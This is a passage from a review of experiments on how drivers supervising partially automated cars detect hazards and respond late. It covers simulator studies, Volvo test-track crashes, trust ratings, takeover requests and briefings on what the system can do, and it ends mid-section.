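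When the researchers fitted both versions of the model to the first failure, however, the low-alertness version did better. It scored 260.4 on the Akaike information criterion, against 266.4 for the expectation version. Lower scores indicate a better fit, after a penalty for the low-alertness version's extra adjustable number. The six-point gap means the data favour the low-alertness version by about 20 to 1, mainly because drivers' responses varied more than the expectation version predicted.

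But the expectation version was at a disadvantage because it assumed that every driver knew exactly how the adaptive system would brake. Real drivers must have had different ideas about this, which would have spread out their responses. The expectation version also predicted the average delay using only numbers fitted to the cruise control drive, whereas the low-alertness version matched the delay it was meant to explain only after *k* was changed from 4.8 to 1.6.

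The timing of the failures also makes low alertness less likely to be the main cause. The first failure came after only two other braking events, about two and a half minutes apart, which left little time for drivers to become drowsy. They had already spent 25 minutes following the same van with ordinary cruise control, which is hardly more stimulating than partially automated driving.

Drivers also responded faster to the second failure than to the first, while practice made no significant difference with ordinary cruise control. A single failure seems to have changed what they expected, though the fright could also have made them more alert.

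The experiment did not measure alertness, and its only evidence about expectations comes from a questionnaire at the end. When asked what had first alerted them to a failure, 27 of the 49 drivers said that the car had not braked as they expected, and 12 said that they had got too close to the van. Nine had not noticed a failure. The researchers count these answers as support for the expectation account, but the support is weak because a drowsy driver who eventually noticed the gap closing could have given the same answers. All the drivers had also experienced two failures by the time they answered.

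The delay could well be longer in ordinary driving. The van always braked where the road narrowed to one lane, so drivers could learn where to be ready. Two failures in 25 minutes is also far more than any owner would tolerate, and drivers still had to steer, unlike in a Level 2 car.

### Seeing a hazard in time and acting late

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* provides better evidence that automation can delay action without delaying detection. Forty-eight people drove through simulated city streets at 30 mph, both manually and with Level 2 automation and their hands off the wheel. They drove once in daylight and once after dark in each mode. Every drive had six events. In three, a pedestrian or an oncoming car crossed the driver's path. In the other three, one seemed about to cross, but the pedestrian stopped short of the road or the car waited.

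Eye tracking showed that drivers first looked at the hazards about equally early with and without automation. The exception was a pedestrian who stopped short of the road, whom drivers noticed sooner at Level 2, but the researchers suspect this was chance. However, drivers braked or steered at different times with and without automation. The table gives these times relative to the moment the hazard became real.

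| Hazard | Manual | Level 2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

Drivers using Level 2 automation tended to wait until they clearly had to act. Manual drivers were much more likely to respond to pedestrians who turned out to be harmless. After dark, their odds of responding were 4.7 times as high as at Level 2 for the pedestrian on the left (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 17) and 14 times as high for the one on the right (3.5 to 55), although both estimates are very uncertain. Waiting reduces the distance left to react, since a car at 30 mph travels about 13 metres every second.

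One explanation the researchers offer is that the drivers may have been waiting for the car to respond, although everyone had been clearly told that it could not detect or respond to hazards. The experiment did not measure what drivers expected the car to do, so this expectation is an inference from the delay.

The delay has other plausible explanations. The researchers had told drivers to keep the automation on as much as possible, so a driver who waited to see whether a pedestrian would stop was following instructions. Drivers also needed time to move their hands back to the wheel or a foot to the brake. Since any steering movement of more than two degrees counted as a response, some early responses in manual driving may have been ordinary steering corrections.

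These explanations could all be partly right, and each suggests a different remedy. Correcting drivers' expectations would do little for someone who is reluctant to switch off the automation. Making it easier to brake briefly without switching it off might help that driver more.

### Taking control without avoiding the crash

Many studies measure how quickly drivers switch off the automation, but *Coming back into the loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) found that this can be a poor indicator of when they start to avoid a crash. In the study, 75 drivers in five groups of 15 used automation on a simulated motorway. For 100 seconds at a time, two groups had a clear view of the road, one of them while repeating numbers aloud. The other three had light fog, heavy fog, or heavy fog with a quiz on the screen.

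The view then cleared, and a flashing symbol told drivers to check whether they needed to take over. In two of the six events, the vehicle ahead braked hard three seconds later, and a driver who did nothing would hit it after another three seconds.

Drivers with a clear view switched off the automation an average of 3.7 seconds after the symbol appeared, compared with 4.5 seconds for those who had been in heavy fog without a quiz. But the groups did not differ significantly in when they began to brake or steer substantially, which was 4.7 to 5.1 seconds after the symbol appeared, on average. After switching off the automation, the drivers with a clear view waited an average of more than a second before braking or steering substantially.

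The accumulation model would predict this if drivers were waiting for enough looming. Most of them started to avoid the vehicle before the inverse time to collision reached 0.3 per second, or 3.3 seconds from impact. In all 16 collisions, the driver started later than that and only braked. Some other drivers started just as late but avoided a collision by steering. In this experiment, 0.3 per second was therefore the point after which late braking no longer worked, rather than a threshold at which drivers begin to act. In recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in manual driving, most drivers reacted within a second of the inverse time to collision reaching about 0.2 per second.

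All 16 collisions happened the first time the vehicle ahead braked hard. Three quarters of them involved drivers who had not yet done the manual drive, which contained similar events. Experiencing the situation once seems to have helped drivers a lot, perhaps because they then expected it or because they had learned that steering works better. Louw and colleagues did not measure expectations, so they could not separate these two explanations. The flashing symbol, the other vehicle's brake lights and a collision alarm all warned drivers, so these were not silent failures.

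A warning does not always make a clear difference. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling driver behavior during automated vehicle platooning failures*, had 64 people supervise a simulated Level 2 car in a line of three vehicles, one second apart at 65 mph. After five miles, the vehicle ahead either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Only half of the drivers got a takeover request. Each person did four drives, which varied in urgency.

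Urgency strongly affected how quickly drivers took over, but the takeover request made no significant difference. That is a problem for the expectation account. The researchers had told all the drivers that the car would ask them to intervene when it reached a limit, so those who got no request should have taken over more slowly.

This result does not rule out a real effect. The median response was slower without a request in every condition, and the experiment may have been too small to detect the difference. The researchers also excluded the 11 drives that ended in a crash, which may have removed some of the slowest responses. They had told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused, so they describe the results as a best case for silent failures. After the first drive, participants would also have learned that something was likely to go wrong.

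McDonald and colleagues fitted the same kind of accumulation model to the braking times, and it matched them better than a standard statistical curve for reaction times. The best-fitting value of *m* was −0.3 per second. Since the model subtracts *m*, evidence would build up at 0.3 per second even without looming, and the driver would brake after about 3.3 seconds. So these drivers do not seem to have been waiting only for looming. The additional evidence could reflect the takeover requests, the brake lights or a general readiness to intervene.

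### Hands on the wheel and a busy mind

If drivers act late partly because they need time to get ready to move, keeping them physically involved should help. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, 24 drivers used two kinds of steering in a simulated car that steered towards a motorcycle. With shared control, the driver and the automation both steered continuously, and the driver could feel what the automation was doing. With traded control, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over.

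Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster with shared control and kept slightly further from a collision, by 0.35 standard deviations. A difference in how often drivers expected failures probably cannot explain the result, because every automated drive contained a failure, whichever kind of steering it used. Drivers may have noticed the failure before they could see it, by feeling the wheel begin to turn the wrong way.

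Some of the difference in reaction time may come from how the researchers measured it. They timed drivers until they took over with traded control, but only until they first pushed against the automation with shared control. Engström and colleagues describe a reflex that makes people's arms resist when a steering wheel moves unexpectedly, so some of the fastest reactions with shared control may have been reflexes rather than decisions. The smaller improvement in time to collision is better evidence that shared control helped.

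Drivers who reacted later reported feeling more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. This may be because a late reaction requires a larger correction, which feels more like being in charge. A driver's sense of control is a poor guide to how early they will step in. The researchers asked drivers about trust after each trial, but not about how likely they thought another failure was.

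Physical involvement also helped in a 2025 experiment by Hussain and colleagues, cited in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*. Drivers using Level 2 automation reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than off it. This matters because regulators are beginning to allow hands-off driving.

Thinking about something else can also delay drivers, especially when a hazard is easy to overlook. *When Takeovers Require Cognitive Control* reports a simulator experiment that compared manual driving with partial automation on city streets. Participants did a "2-back" task, comparing each item in a sequence with the one two places before it. They got no takeover requests, so they had to decide for themselves when to act.

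The task affected responses most when the hazard was inconspicuous, such as a pedestrian gradually approaching the road. Drivers using automation acted less proactively, let situations become more critical and were more affected by the task. The researchers conclude that responding to a hazard takes more deliberate thought with automation. A manual driver who sees a pedestrian near the kerb can ease off the accelerator out of habit, but a supervising driver has to decide whether to overrule the car.

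This may explain why *Coming back into the loop* found no such effect. Drivers with a clear view began avoiding the vehicle ahead after 4.93 seconds if they repeated numbers and after 4.95 seconds if they had no other task. A vehicle braking hard straight ahead is difficult to miss, and the driver has little to decide. Repeating the last number is also easier than remembering the one before it, and with 15 drivers in each group, the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

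### Measuring what drivers expect

In most of these experiments, researchers changed the automation, the view or the driver's workload and inferred drivers' expectations from what happened next. In the adaptive cruise control experiment, many drivers said afterwards that the car had not braked as they expected, but the researchers had asked them only what first alerted them to a failure. Trust ratings also do not show when a driver thinks the car should start braking.

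In *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025) changed drivers' expectations while keeping the scene the same. They asked 24 people driving manually in a simulator to brake whenever a red and white octagon, much like a road sign, appeared. The octagon appeared in half of the trials throughout. In one part of the experiment, it was the only sign participants had to look out for. In two others, distracting signs appeared in two thirds of the trials.

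The researchers then compared only the trials in which the octagon appeared alone. Participants took longer to respond when they had reason to expect distracting signs, and the delay was greater when those signs looked more like the octagon. Because the octagon was equally common throughout, the low-prevalence effect cannot explain the delay.

The experiment shows that expectations can slow braking even when drivers see the same thing. But its participants expected distractions, which is a different reason to wait than expecting the car to brake.

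A similar approach could test the looming account directly. Drivers could watch the automation approach slower vehicles and press a button when they thought it should have started braking. Researchers would then stage one silent failure. If the account is right, drivers who pressed the button later should take longer to intervene, even after allowing for differences in alertness and general reaction speed. If they don't, waiting for the car to brake is probably not the main reason drivers act late.

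## Test-track crashes with eyes on the obstacle

Experiments at Volvo provide some of the clearest evidence that drivers can look at a hazard and still rely on the car to avoid it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers in a real car on a test track. In the second and third, the car headed for an obstacle without braking, steering or giving a warning. Of the 76 drivers in those two experiments, 21 (28%) hit it, although the researchers had told them that the car had limits and that they had to supervise it. The 95% confidence interval for the crash rate is about 19% to 39%.

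### Half an hour behind a lead vehicle

All the participants worked for Volvo Cars, though not on developing automation. The researchers told them the study was about their experience of autonomous driving. Each participant supervised a Volvo XC90 as it followed a robot-controlled XC90 around a rural road circuit near Gothenburg at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. They rated their sleepiness about every six minutes. They could override the automation at any time by steering or braking.

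Victor and colleagues report that special software drove the car, following the road and keeping a constant gap to the lead vehicle, with a safety driver as backup. But Pipkorn and colleagues, who analysed the same drives, call the set-up "Wizard of Oz", which suggests that the safety driver was in control. The difference probably mattered little to participants because the car drove almost faultlessly.

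The obstacle came after 30 minutes. Drivers could first see it from about 11 seconds away, as the car passed over a crest, but the lead vehicle hid it about three seconds later. The lead vehicle swerved around the obstacle when the car was about three seconds from it. The obstacle was either a full garbage bag or an inflatable "balloon car", and the researchers counted any contact as a crash.

### A car that stopped by itself

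None of the 30 drivers in the first experiment crashed, because their car braked for the balloon car. The researchers told participants that the car could drive itself for the whole trip but asked them to supervise it anyway. Participants had to keep their hands off the wheel and could not use a phone. The car never reminded them to watch the road.

All 30 drivers looked away for more than two seconds at least once, 11 for more than eight seconds and three for more than 18, counting time with their eyes closed. In the longest glance, a driver gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds. One driver was asleep when the balloon car appeared. After the car had stopped, a test leader asked this driver to press the brake, but the driver pressed the accelerator.

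Six drivers steered to avoid the balloon car, but only one did so before the car began to brake. Fourteen said they had intervened or felt an impulse to. Among the other 16, the most common explanation was that they trusted the car. On average, drivers rated their trust that it would handle the situation at about 6 out of 7.

That trust was reasonable, since the researchers had said the car could drive itself and it did stop. The experiment also can't show how many drivers would have crashed if the car hadn't braked. It braked two seconds before impact, and in the later experiments even drivers with little trust in the car typically started steering slightly after that point. Some of the 24 who did nothing might therefore have acted in time.

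Most drivers in *Do you trust me?* also did not intervene when, after a couple of hours on public roads, the car swerved by itself around a suddenly revealed hazard. The researchers inferred trust from the lack of intervention rather than measuring it with a questionnaire, but a driver who sees the car already avoiding a hazard has little reason to intervene.

### Attention reminders and a garbage bag

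For the second experiment, 16 drivers read a two-page manual explaining that the car's sensors had limitations and that drivers had to supervise continuously, as in normal driving. The car displayed a reminder when a driver looked away for 3.4 seconds straight, or mostly looked away over a 12-second period. If the driver ignored the reminder or looked away for seven seconds, the reminder icon turned red and the car slowed gently. A person in the back seat triggered the reminders by hand while watching video of the driver's face.

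No one in this experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. The median driver's share of glances over two seconds fell from 11.3% in the first experiment to 7.0%. But drivers looked away more often, at 664 times an hour compared with 566, and the time they spent looking at the road rose only from 78.8% to 81.6%. The main change was that drivers took shorter glances, averaging about 1.0 seconds, down from 1.35 (time spent looking away divided by number of glances). This change cannot be attributed to the reminders alone, because the manual also gave these drivers a clearer idea of their job.

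After 15 minutes, the car slowly drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car eventually steered back by itself. The garbage bag appeared 15 minutes later, and five drivers hit it.

In the adaptive cruise control experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers responded faster to a second failure than to the first. The lane drift did not prepare drivers as well for the garbage bag, possibly because the two hazards were so different. Drivers who did nothing about the drift also saw the car correct itself, which could have reassured them that they did not need to intervene. Since everyone experienced the drift, the test-track experiment cannot show whether it helped at all.

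None of the five drivers who hit the bag touched the steering wheel in the last 15 seconds. The other 11 were all holding it by the end. One of the five had been about to steer but "thought the car would steer away from the bag", and said they had not known they were supposed to act on their own. Two said they had decided not to intervene. Some drivers mentioned that this was a controlled test, in which hitting the bag would probably not be dangerous.

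### Classroom training and hands on the wheel

Drivers in the third experiment had less chance of misunderstanding the car's limits. All 60 attended a 30-minute class, usually between a day and two weeks beforehand, which explained that the car could not detect objects on the road and that drivers would have to brake or steer around them. Everyone got reminders to pay attention. Half also had to keep their hands on the wheel, with a visual reminder after five seconds without contact and a sound after ten.

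| Preparation | Hands-on-wheel rule | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | No | Garbage bag | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Class | No | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Class | No | Balloon car | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Class | Yes | Garbage bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Class | Yes | Balloon car | 15 | 5 (33%) |

The differences between these groups are small enough to be due to chance. Victor and colleagues conclude that instructions and reminders did not stop some drivers from overtrusting the car. But the experiments cannot show how many crashes the instructions prevented, because every driver who had to avoid the obstacle had received some instructions. Without them, the crash rate might have been much higher than 28%.

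The evidence on the hands rule is better, because drivers with and without the rule took the same class. In the third experiment, nine of 30 drivers crashed with the rule and seven of 30 without it. Including the second experiment, which had no such rule, brings the total without it to 12 of 46. Drivers with the rule did not start steering earlier either. In the third experiment, the median driver started to steer 1.31 seconds before the obstacle with the rule and 1.58 seconds before it without the rule.

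The rule could still reduce crashes modestly. In the third experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in crash rates runs from 16 percentage points lower with the rule to 29 points higher. But having their hands on the wheel did not ensure that drivers used them to avoid a crash. Of the nine drivers who crashed despite the rule, seven had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the collision.

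Holding the wheel may help more when the car steers the wrong way, because the driver can feel the error and resist it. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored attention reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. More of them then responded successfully when the car drifted out of its lane. A driver about to hit an obstacle straight ahead feels nothing unusual through the wheel, because the car is holding its lane.

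A hands-on-wheel rule could also prevent crashes by making it harder to use a phone. These experiments did not test that, so they provide little support for dropping such rules in cars whose drivers are tempted to text.

### Noticing early and steering late

Pipkorn and colleagues looked for where the drivers' responses went wrong by comparing the timing of each step between 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle and 26 who reported low trust. They excluded four drivers whose trust fell in between. The times below are medians, in seconds before the car reached the obstacle.

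| Response | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Showed surprise | 7.57 s | 7.34 s |
| Put hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.23 s | 2.40 s |
| Started to steer | 1.10 s | 1.91 s |
| Drivers who braked | 1 | 4 |
| Drivers who crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, shortly after the obstacle disappeared behind the lead vehicle. But the high-trust drivers started to steer 0.8 seconds later than the other group, by which time the car had travelled another 16 metres. This suggests that they steered later because they took longer to decide that they had to act, not because they noticed the obstacle later.

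The comparison between obstacles supports the same conclusion. In the third experiment, drivers showed surprise two seconds earlier for the balloon car than for the garbage bag, probably because the car was larger. But they did not steer significantly earlier, and eight of 30 drivers hit each obstacle.

A short delay matters because the car has to move sideways much more sharply when less time is left. To move 2 metres sideways in *t* seconds at a constant acceleration, it needs

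sideways acceleration = 2 × 2/*t*² = 4/*t*² metres per second squared

A driver who starts to steer 1.91 seconds before reaching the obstacle needs a lateral acceleration of 1.1 m/s² to avoid it. Starting at 1.10 seconds requires 3.3 m/s², and starting at 0.7 seconds requires 8.2 m/s², which is close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road. In practice, drivers need more time because they cannot turn the wheel instantly.

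The results fit this calculation. All 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle started steering at least a second before reaching it. Of the 21 who crashed, 11 steered too late and 10 never steered. Seven of the 21 did not put their hands on the wheel, and none braked.

If trust were unrelated to crashing, the chance of all 21 crashes falling in the high-trust group would be about 1 in 110,000. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed, but the true crash rate for such drivers could still be as high as 11%.

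Of the 46 high-trust drivers, 25 avoided the obstacle. These 25 took hold of the wheel and steered at nearly the same times as the low-trust drivers, so the 21 who crashed account for most of the delay in the table. Those 21 showed surprise later than the other high-trust drivers, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Drivers who trust the car may still avoid a crash if they notice the obstacle early enough to see that the car is not responding.

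### What the drivers who crashed expected

Drivers rated their trust only after encountering the obstacle, so the outcome could have influenced their ratings. A driver who had done nothing and hit it might explain the inaction by saying "I trusted the car", while one who had steered around it might conclude that they had not trusted the car. Either answer would create a link between trust and crashing, even if both drivers had started with the same expectation.

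Hindsight could also have weakened the link between trust and crashing, because hitting an obstacle could lower a driver's trust in the car. Yet drivers who crashed still rated their trust at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. The drivers who crashed were presumably describing what they had believed beforehand, or justifying what they had done. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the ratings cannot show that trust caused the crashes.

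The researchers also asked drivers more directly about their expectations. Pipkorn and colleagues report that in *What were they thinking?* (Gustavsson and colleagues, 2018), 20 of the 21 drivers who crashed (95%) said they had expected the car to act. About 77% said they had not realised they needed to act or had realised it too late. Among drivers who avoided the obstacle, 85% said they had realised they needed to act, though some only late. These answers are closer to what "expectation mismatch" means than a trust rating is, but the drivers also gave them in hindsight.

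Some drivers explained why they had this expectation. One said that the car "had acted error-free during the drive thus far" and had kept braking behind the lead vehicle. This driver had heard a warning about obstacles in the class, but the smooth drive seems to have influenced the driver's expectation more.

Waiting for the car to act may not explain every crash. Three of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised early that they had to intervene. Across both experiments, ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle before the lead vehicle swerved, although their eyes had been on it when it first became visible.

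Those ten may have looked at the obstacle without registering it. Victor and colleagues think drivers were paying attention but predicted the wrong outcome, as in the predictive processing account. They acknowledge that failures of perception or memory could also explain the results. Both explanations could be true, since a driver who expects the car to deal with obstacles has less reason to take note of a distant one.

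### Less attention before the obstacle appeared

The drivers who crashed were looking at the road at the end, but they had watched it less beforehand. Pipkorn and colleagues found that all but one of the 76 drivers looked ahead continuously during the last two seconds. But just before the obstacle came into view, those who later crashed were looking ahead about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away at least once in the final five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. Some of those who crashed may have missed the start of the lead vehicle's swerve.

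This pattern went back further. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) analysed the full drives of 54 of the participants and found three kinds of behaviour that were more common among drivers who crashed:

- They looked at the road ahead less. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, this applied to 70% of those who crashed.
- They kept their gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road.
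- They took longer to look back at the road after an attention reminder.

A monitoring system that counts only eyes-off-road time would flag drivers who look away a lot but give the best score to one who stares straight ahead. A fixed stare can be a sign that a driver is thinking about something else. Drivers who are monitoring traffic usually also check their mirrors and surroundings.

Tivesten and colleagues combined the three measures in an algorithm that identified very accurately which drivers had crashed. They suggest that cars with eye trackers could use it to detect disengaged drivers and then restrict or switch off the automation. But if these 54 drivers crashed at the same rate as the whole group, only about 15 crashed. An algorithm tuned to so few crashes could partly be fitting chance patterns, so it needs to be tested on new drivers.

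The cameras recorded drivers' glances before anyone crashed, so hindsight cannot explain the glance results. They are a useful supplement to the trust ratings, but they do not measure what drivers expected. A driver might look away because they expect the car to cope, are tired or find the track boring, and any of these might also make them slow to act.

### No crashes after a takeover request or with cruise control

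In a later experiment with the same manoeuvre, no one crashed. *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports a test of 48 other Volvo employees on the same track, all with the balloon car as the obstacle. Two groups used automation that was supposed to need no supervision, as at Level 3. They could read, use a phone or watch a tablet while a hidden driver in the back controlled the car with a second steering wheel and pedals. One group got a takeover request 18 seconds before the obstacle, and the other 9 seconds before. They took control by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel.

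A third group drove with adaptive cruise control, which meant that they had to steer the car themselves. They got no warning.

| Group | Drivers | Noticed the obstacle before the lead vehicle swerved | Average start of steering before the obstacle | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover request at 18 s | 16 | 12 | 3.2 s | 0 |
| Takeover request at 9 s | 17 | 6 | 2.5 s | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 15 | 15 | 2.8 s | 0 |

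People who had been free to use their phones did better than people who had been supervising the car. But every driver who got a takeover request had switched off the automation and put their hands on the wheel before the lead vehicle swerved, so they were already driving manually and had no reason to wait for the car to respond. All but one of the 33 said they had understood that they needed to act.

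*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes another test-track experiment in which no one crashed. The car issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard became visible. Drivers responded much as they did in manual driving, whether they had used the automation for a short or a longer period.

A supervising driver often cannot get such a request, because a car cannot warn of an obstacle it has not detected. The 2022 study suggests that vehicles could warn one another by radio, which would help if a vehicle ahead had recognised the danger. Even then, the warning would have to come early. Three drivers in the 18-second group took at least ten seconds to switch off the automation, so they might well have crashed with only nine seconds' warning. Two had trouble with the buttons, and one was sitting with both feet on the seat, holding a phone and a notebook.

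Late requests may also explain why simulator studies have found worse driving after automation. In most of them, the request comes about seven seconds before a collision, when the hazard appears. Drivers then have to put down what they are holding, find the wheel and understand the situation all at once. On the track, they did the first two before the hazard was revealed. However, Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, reports that drivers looked at the road ahead less than manual drivers for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request.

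The cruise control group is more relevant to Level 2 because its drivers were responsible throughout and got no warning. None of these 15 drivers crashed, while eight of the 30 supervising drivers who faced the balloon car in the earlier experiments hit it. If both groups had the same risk, the chance of no crashes among the cruise control drivers would be only about 3%. This suggests that having to steer protects drivers, although the groups took part in different experiments.

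Having to steer could protect drivers with cruise control in several ways. They know the car will not steer around anything, so they have less reason to wait for it. They also have to watch the road to stay in their lane. All 15 had noticed the obstacle beforehand, and they started steering an average of 0.47 seconds after the lead vehicle began to swerve. That is very fast for a complete surprise, so they had probably been preparing to act. The experiment cannot separate the effect of their expectations from the effect of watching more closely.

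Misplaced trust also may not explain the whole delay among supervising drivers. Even those with low trust steered a median of 1.91 seconds before reaching the obstacle, while drivers with cruise control steered an average of 2.8 seconds before. The comparison is rough because it uses a median for one group and a mean for the other, and because some of the low-trust drivers faced the garbage bag. But it suggests that supervising may delay steering even when drivers do not count on the car, perhaps because they have to take hold of the wheel or decide whether to override the automation.

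### From the track to the road

The 28% crash rate could be too high or too low for ordinary driving. Participants knew they were in a study with experimenters in the car, and they could see that nothing on the track was likely to hurt them. Some may have let the car continue out of curiosity. A driver on a real road might also reasonably choose to run over a garbage bag, especially with traffic in the next lane. The balloon car is a better stand-in for a serious hazard, but it does not look quite like a real car.

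Pipkorn argues that people may take more risks in a simulator because they know it is not real. Using a moving car on a track reduces this problem but does not remove it. If drivers did not react because the obstacle was soft, the cruise control group should have crashed too, since it faced the same balloon car. So a lack of danger alone probably cannot explain why so many supervising drivers did nothing.

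Other features of the test may have made drivers more careful than they would be on the road. They had only half an hour to get used to the car, had recently learned what it could not do, and could not pass the time with a phone. But carmaker employees may trust their company's cars more than other people do, and an empty track gives a supervising driver little to watch.

Drivers had only about three seconds from the swerve to the collision, and every crash happened at the same kind of event. The results are weaker evidence about hazards that develop slowly, such as a traffic jam visible from far away, where a driver who waits for the car to brake has more time to notice that it is not braking.

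Volvo also had a stake in the research. All six researchers on the 2018 study worked there, and two of the four on the 2021 analysis had Volvo affiliations. *Autonomous Driving Effects on Sustainable Transportation (ADEST)*, a page by the Swedish state innovation agency Vinnova, lists Volvo as coordinator of the project that funded the experiments, with 90 million Swedish kronor from the agency. The finding that more than a quarter of Volvo's own trained employees crashed while supervising its car is unflattering to the company, but it also supports the case for automation that does not rely on a supervising driver, which the project was working on. A repeat by researchers without industry ties, using drivers who do not work for a carmaker and asking them what they expect before the obstacle appears, would settle much of the doubt about the trust ratings.

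## Experiments that change what drivers expect

To show that expectation itself affects behaviour, researchers have to change what some drivers expect and keep everything else the same. Asking the Volvo drivers what they expected before the obstacle appeared would not have been enough, because a driver who expects few hazards may also be tired, inexperienced or careless. Researchers have tried briefing drivers differently, staging a failure, and having the car signal when trouble is likely. These methods often changed where drivers looked or kept their hands, but had less consistent effects on how quickly drivers dealt with a hazard. Few of the experiments could test for an effect on crashes.

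### Promising drivers a more capable car

*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) tested whether drivers behave differently after hearing that a car is good. The researchers ran the experiment at Virginia Tech for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The 96 participants supervised an Infiniti Q50 whose steering assistance the researchers had modified.

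Before driving, half of the participants watched a video that said the car would centre itself in the lane and handle most curves, and that they "may need to intervene in rare circumstances". The other half heard that the car would make slight corrections, might have difficulty on curves and would probably need their help. An experimenter repeated the message in the car.

The researchers also varied how well the car actually steered. The capable version stayed in the middle of the lane and took most curves by itself. The less capable version sometimes drifted from one lane marking to the other and needed help on curves. The researchers paired each of the two promises with each version, giving four groups of 24 drivers, to separate the effect of what drivers had heard from the effect of what they saw. Adaptive cruise control handled speed the same way for everyone.

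Participants first drove for about 45 minutes on public roads. They then did 12 trials at 40 mph on a closed track, four while texting, four while watching a video on a phone and four with no secondary task. The researchers let them do the tasks as they felt comfortable, and the car never reminded them to hold the wheel.

The surprise event came in the seventh trial, without any alert. For half of the drivers, a safety driver in the back seat used hidden controls to steer the car over the right lane marking. For the other half, the vehicle ahead swerved aside, revealing a second vehicle that had braked from 40 to 20 mph.

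On public roads, drivers who had been told the car was highly capable had 3.1 times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.3), whichever version of the car they had. The odds ratio was also 3.1 just before the surprise event (1.0 to 9.4). If 20% of the other drivers had their hands off the wheel, an odds ratio of 3.1 would mean about 44% of the drivers told the car was highly capable did.

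This is some evidence, though not strong, that words alone can change behaviour. Both confidence intervals start at about 1.0, which would mean no difference, and the promise had no significant effect on hand placement in the other track trials. The raw counts from public roads are also similar. Drivers kept their hands on the wheel throughout 63 of 144 samples in the group promised high capability and 66 of 144 in the other group. The model used to calculate the odds ratio for public roads accounts for each driver's habits, which tends to make odds ratios larger than the overall difference between groups.

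Among drivers of the capable version, those promised high capability spent 6.4 percentage points more of their time on the track looking away from the road (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 11.6), or about one extra second in every 15. Among drivers of the less capable version, the same promise was associated with 4 points less time looking away, but the difference was not statistically significant. These drivers had watched the car wander between the lane markings and presumably stopped believing what they had heard. If so, exaggerated advertising could do more harm when a system performs well enough to seem to confirm it.

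### Why the promise may not have changed response times

Neither the promise nor the car's real capability significantly changed how long drivers took to resolve the surprise event. In 13 of the 96 cases, the driver had not reacted when the experimenter stepped in after six seconds. Russell and colleagues counted these response times as at least six seconds, which is better than excluding the slowest drivers.

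The response-time measure was poorly suited to detecting drivers who wait for the car to act, which weakens the simplest reading of the results, that a promise makes drivers less prepared but no slower. When the slow vehicle appeared, timing ended either when the driver released the brake after braking or when adaptive cruise control had slowed the car to match the vehicle ahead. A driver who braked at once and a driver who did nothing could therefore get similar times. Several drivers left the braking to the car while looking ahead, and said they wanted to "see what the car would do".

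The promise was also about steering, so it gave drivers no reason to expect more or less from the cruise control. Yet half of them faced a slow vehicle instead of a lane departure. In addition, 62 of the 96 drivers already had their hands on the wheel when the event began, which made a difference in readiness less likely to affect the outcome.

The test statistic for the promise, 2.8, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, so the result is not clearly null. With 48 drivers per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.6 standard deviations and will often miss smaller ones. A delay of a few tenths of a second can decide whether a driver avoids an obstacle, so a difference too small for this experiment to detect could still cause crashes.

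### Other briefings

The first description drivers get of a system may affect their attitudes for longer than it affects their understanding. Russell and colleagues describe a 2013 simulator experiment in which Beggiato and Krems gave drivers one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was correct, one left out the possible failures and one included problems that never happened. As drivers used the system, their understanding of it converged on the truth, but the first description had a lasting effect on trust and acceptance. Drivers also monitored the system less after long use.

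A briefing that matches drivers' experience can affect how often they crash. Russell and colleagues also describe a 2003 simulator experiment by Bliss and Acton, who told drivers how often a collision alarm would be right and then made it right 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. Drivers whose alarm was right half the time hit approaching vehicles significantly less often than those whose alarm was always right. They also checked their mirrors more deliberately before swerving.

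These people were driving manually. The least reliable alarm also made them respond to alarms less often, which could be dangerous in other situations. Because the briefing matched the alarm's real behaviour, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of experience. A warning about rare hazards made no significant difference in the dashcam experiment, which suggests that telling people is often not enough.

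Training might work better if it taught drivers where to look for hazards. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts plan to develop such training in a $140,000 project that runs until the end of 2026. They are first using a simulator and existing data to find out how automation changes the way drivers anticipate hazards.

### After one surprise event

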